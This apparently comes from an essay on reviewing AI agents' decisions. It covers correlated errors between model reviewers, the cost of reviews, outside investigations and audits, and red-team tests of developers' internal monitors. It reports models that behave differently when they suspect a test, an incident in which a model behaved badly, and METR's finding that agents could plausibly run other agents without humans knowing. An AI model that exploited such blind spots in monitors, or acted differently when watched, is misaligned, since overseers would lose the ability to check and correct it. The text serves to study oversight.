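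Most practical reviews of AI agents will use other language models, since people are slow and expensive. This works only if the reviewer's errors differ from the agent's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random choice would give 33 percent. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore not make reviews more independent.

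Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a larger panel helps. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The formula for Schötz's correlated regions, rearranged, gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

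where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Human judges were worth 5.8 votes by the same measure.

The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member alone 71.8 percent. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of sentences on which people disagree, and several of the models are now old. But Kohli found a similar result on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

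Choosing a reviewer from a different company may bring little benefit. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false statement. If the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false statements and the second a share p₂, they both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20 percent of plans. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly accept 4 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 within model families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. At that correlation, both would wrongly accept 9.8 percent. Using models from different families, for which the correlation was 0.26, would lower this only to 8.2 percent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate would lower it to 4.2 percent.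 Mixing families helped even less in the real data, where the rate of joint errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. For the server, a more accurate reviewer is probably a better choice than one that only comes from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that models share some errors without knowing the correct answers. A reviewer can ask two models whether the folder holds the only copy of the logs and, separately, whether another copy exists. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both consistently answer that another copy exists when it doesn't, their answers look the same as correct ones, so someone has to check the storage.

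Models may also be more likely to all fail on an open-ended question, such as what deleting the logs might lead to, than on a multiple-choice one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), there were open-ended problems in mathematics, coding and science that none of the models solved, so no method of voting or choosing among them could have found the answer. Estimates based on pairs of models understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. It almost never happened on multiple-choice questions, even with the same science questions.

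### Weak reviewers, expensive reviews and recognisable tests

The reviewer may be less capable than the agent. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others' answers, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers when its own were wrong. A weak reviewer could similarly approve an agent's plan to delete data that should be kept, and reject a plan to archive it.

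The agent can make the reviewer's job easier by supplying claims that are simple to test. Restoring one file from the archive shows that the copy works and takes much less skill than designing the archive. Guaranteed Safe AI relies on the same advantage, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. This approach does not help with consequences that nobody can test in advance, such as an auditor's reaction.

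Review also takes time and money. Blocking guardrails increased token use about sixfold on office tasks, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing in six days. A company can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose that one in ten plans to delete the only copy of a record is a mistake, that each mistake costs £1,367, and that a review catches 70 percent of them. Each review is worth about £96. If a routine clean-up has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £200, the same review is worth 14p. Companies will reasonably review only some plans in full, but they should not choose those plans by relying on the agent's own label for the files.

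Many reviews also involve trial runs, and a model that suspects a trial may behave differently than it would in real work. A reviewer who tests an agent on an imitation server may therefore not learn how it would treat a real one. Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercise had this weakness, and the company's tests before release had also failed to show how badly Mythos 5 would behave.

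Reviewing a random sample of the agent's real decisions would avoid this problem, because the agent would have no separate test to recognise. But the sample will contain few rare and dangerous cases, and nobody should create such cases on a real server. The reviewer therefore needs evidence from both tests and real decisions, and has no sure way to combine them. Anthropic calls the design of tests that predict behaviour in real use an open research problem.

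### Disagreements that review cannot settle

Suppose every requirement is met, the archive is unavailable and everyone agrees that the chance of an audit is 2 percent. As before, deletion is cheaper than more storage if only the company's losses count, but more expensive if its customers' losses count in full. The reviewer can point this out and calculate that deletion becomes the worse plan once the company gives its customers' losses more than about 68 percent of the weight it gives its own.

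Running more simulations can't determine how much weight the customers' loss should get. If the reviewer chooses the weight, the reviewer's values replace the agent's, and the result may look more objective than it is. The company's managers could choose it, but they gain from leaving the customers' loss out. A law or a contract could set the weight instead. If neither does, the customers have a good claim to be consulted, since they would bear the loss.

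### What companies and lawmakers have set up

Several kinds of outside and internal review already exist for AI developers, but most of them examine models or company procedures.

| Arrangement | Main subject | Does it examine individual decisions by agents? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report | The most capable internal models at four companies | Not as its main task |
| METR's incident investigations | What agents did in a particular incident | Yes, afterwards |
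| OpenAI's safety cases | Whether a model is safe enough for its next use | No |
| Illinois audits | Whether a developer follows its own safety framework | No |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | What agents do inside the company | Yes, but the developer runs it |

METR works through agreements with AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR also received private information about how the companies used these models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running a small group of agents without any human knowing.

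The Hugging Face investigation looked much more closely at what agents decided and why. At OpenAI's offices, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research read the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model involved. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data, which METR says greatly improved the work.

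METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some decisions in drafting the report, but it stands by its findings. A critic quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praises the investigators' work but objects that their future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. This is a fair objection to the arrangement, since OpenAI could have refused them access.

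According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

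A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and would review a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also assesses severe risks from whole models. A safety case would not judge an individual action, such as deleting one company's logs, but it could state that a separate reviewer checks every irreversible action. It would then need evidence that the reviewer works.

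Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and the annual audits begin in January 2028. The audits apply to developers that build the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

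NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published framework. A developer that promises less therefore has less to prove. The law also focuses on very large harms. A non-final version of the bill, in Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the frameworks must cover risks from developers' internal use of their models. If a framework promised to review agents' irreversible actions, an auditor could ask for a sample of those reviews.

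Until then, the checks on individual actions belong mostly to the developers, though outsiders have tested some of them. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff looked for weaknesses in the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. A Redwood employee joined them for the OpenAI exercise. The testers found several new vulnerabilities in each exercise.
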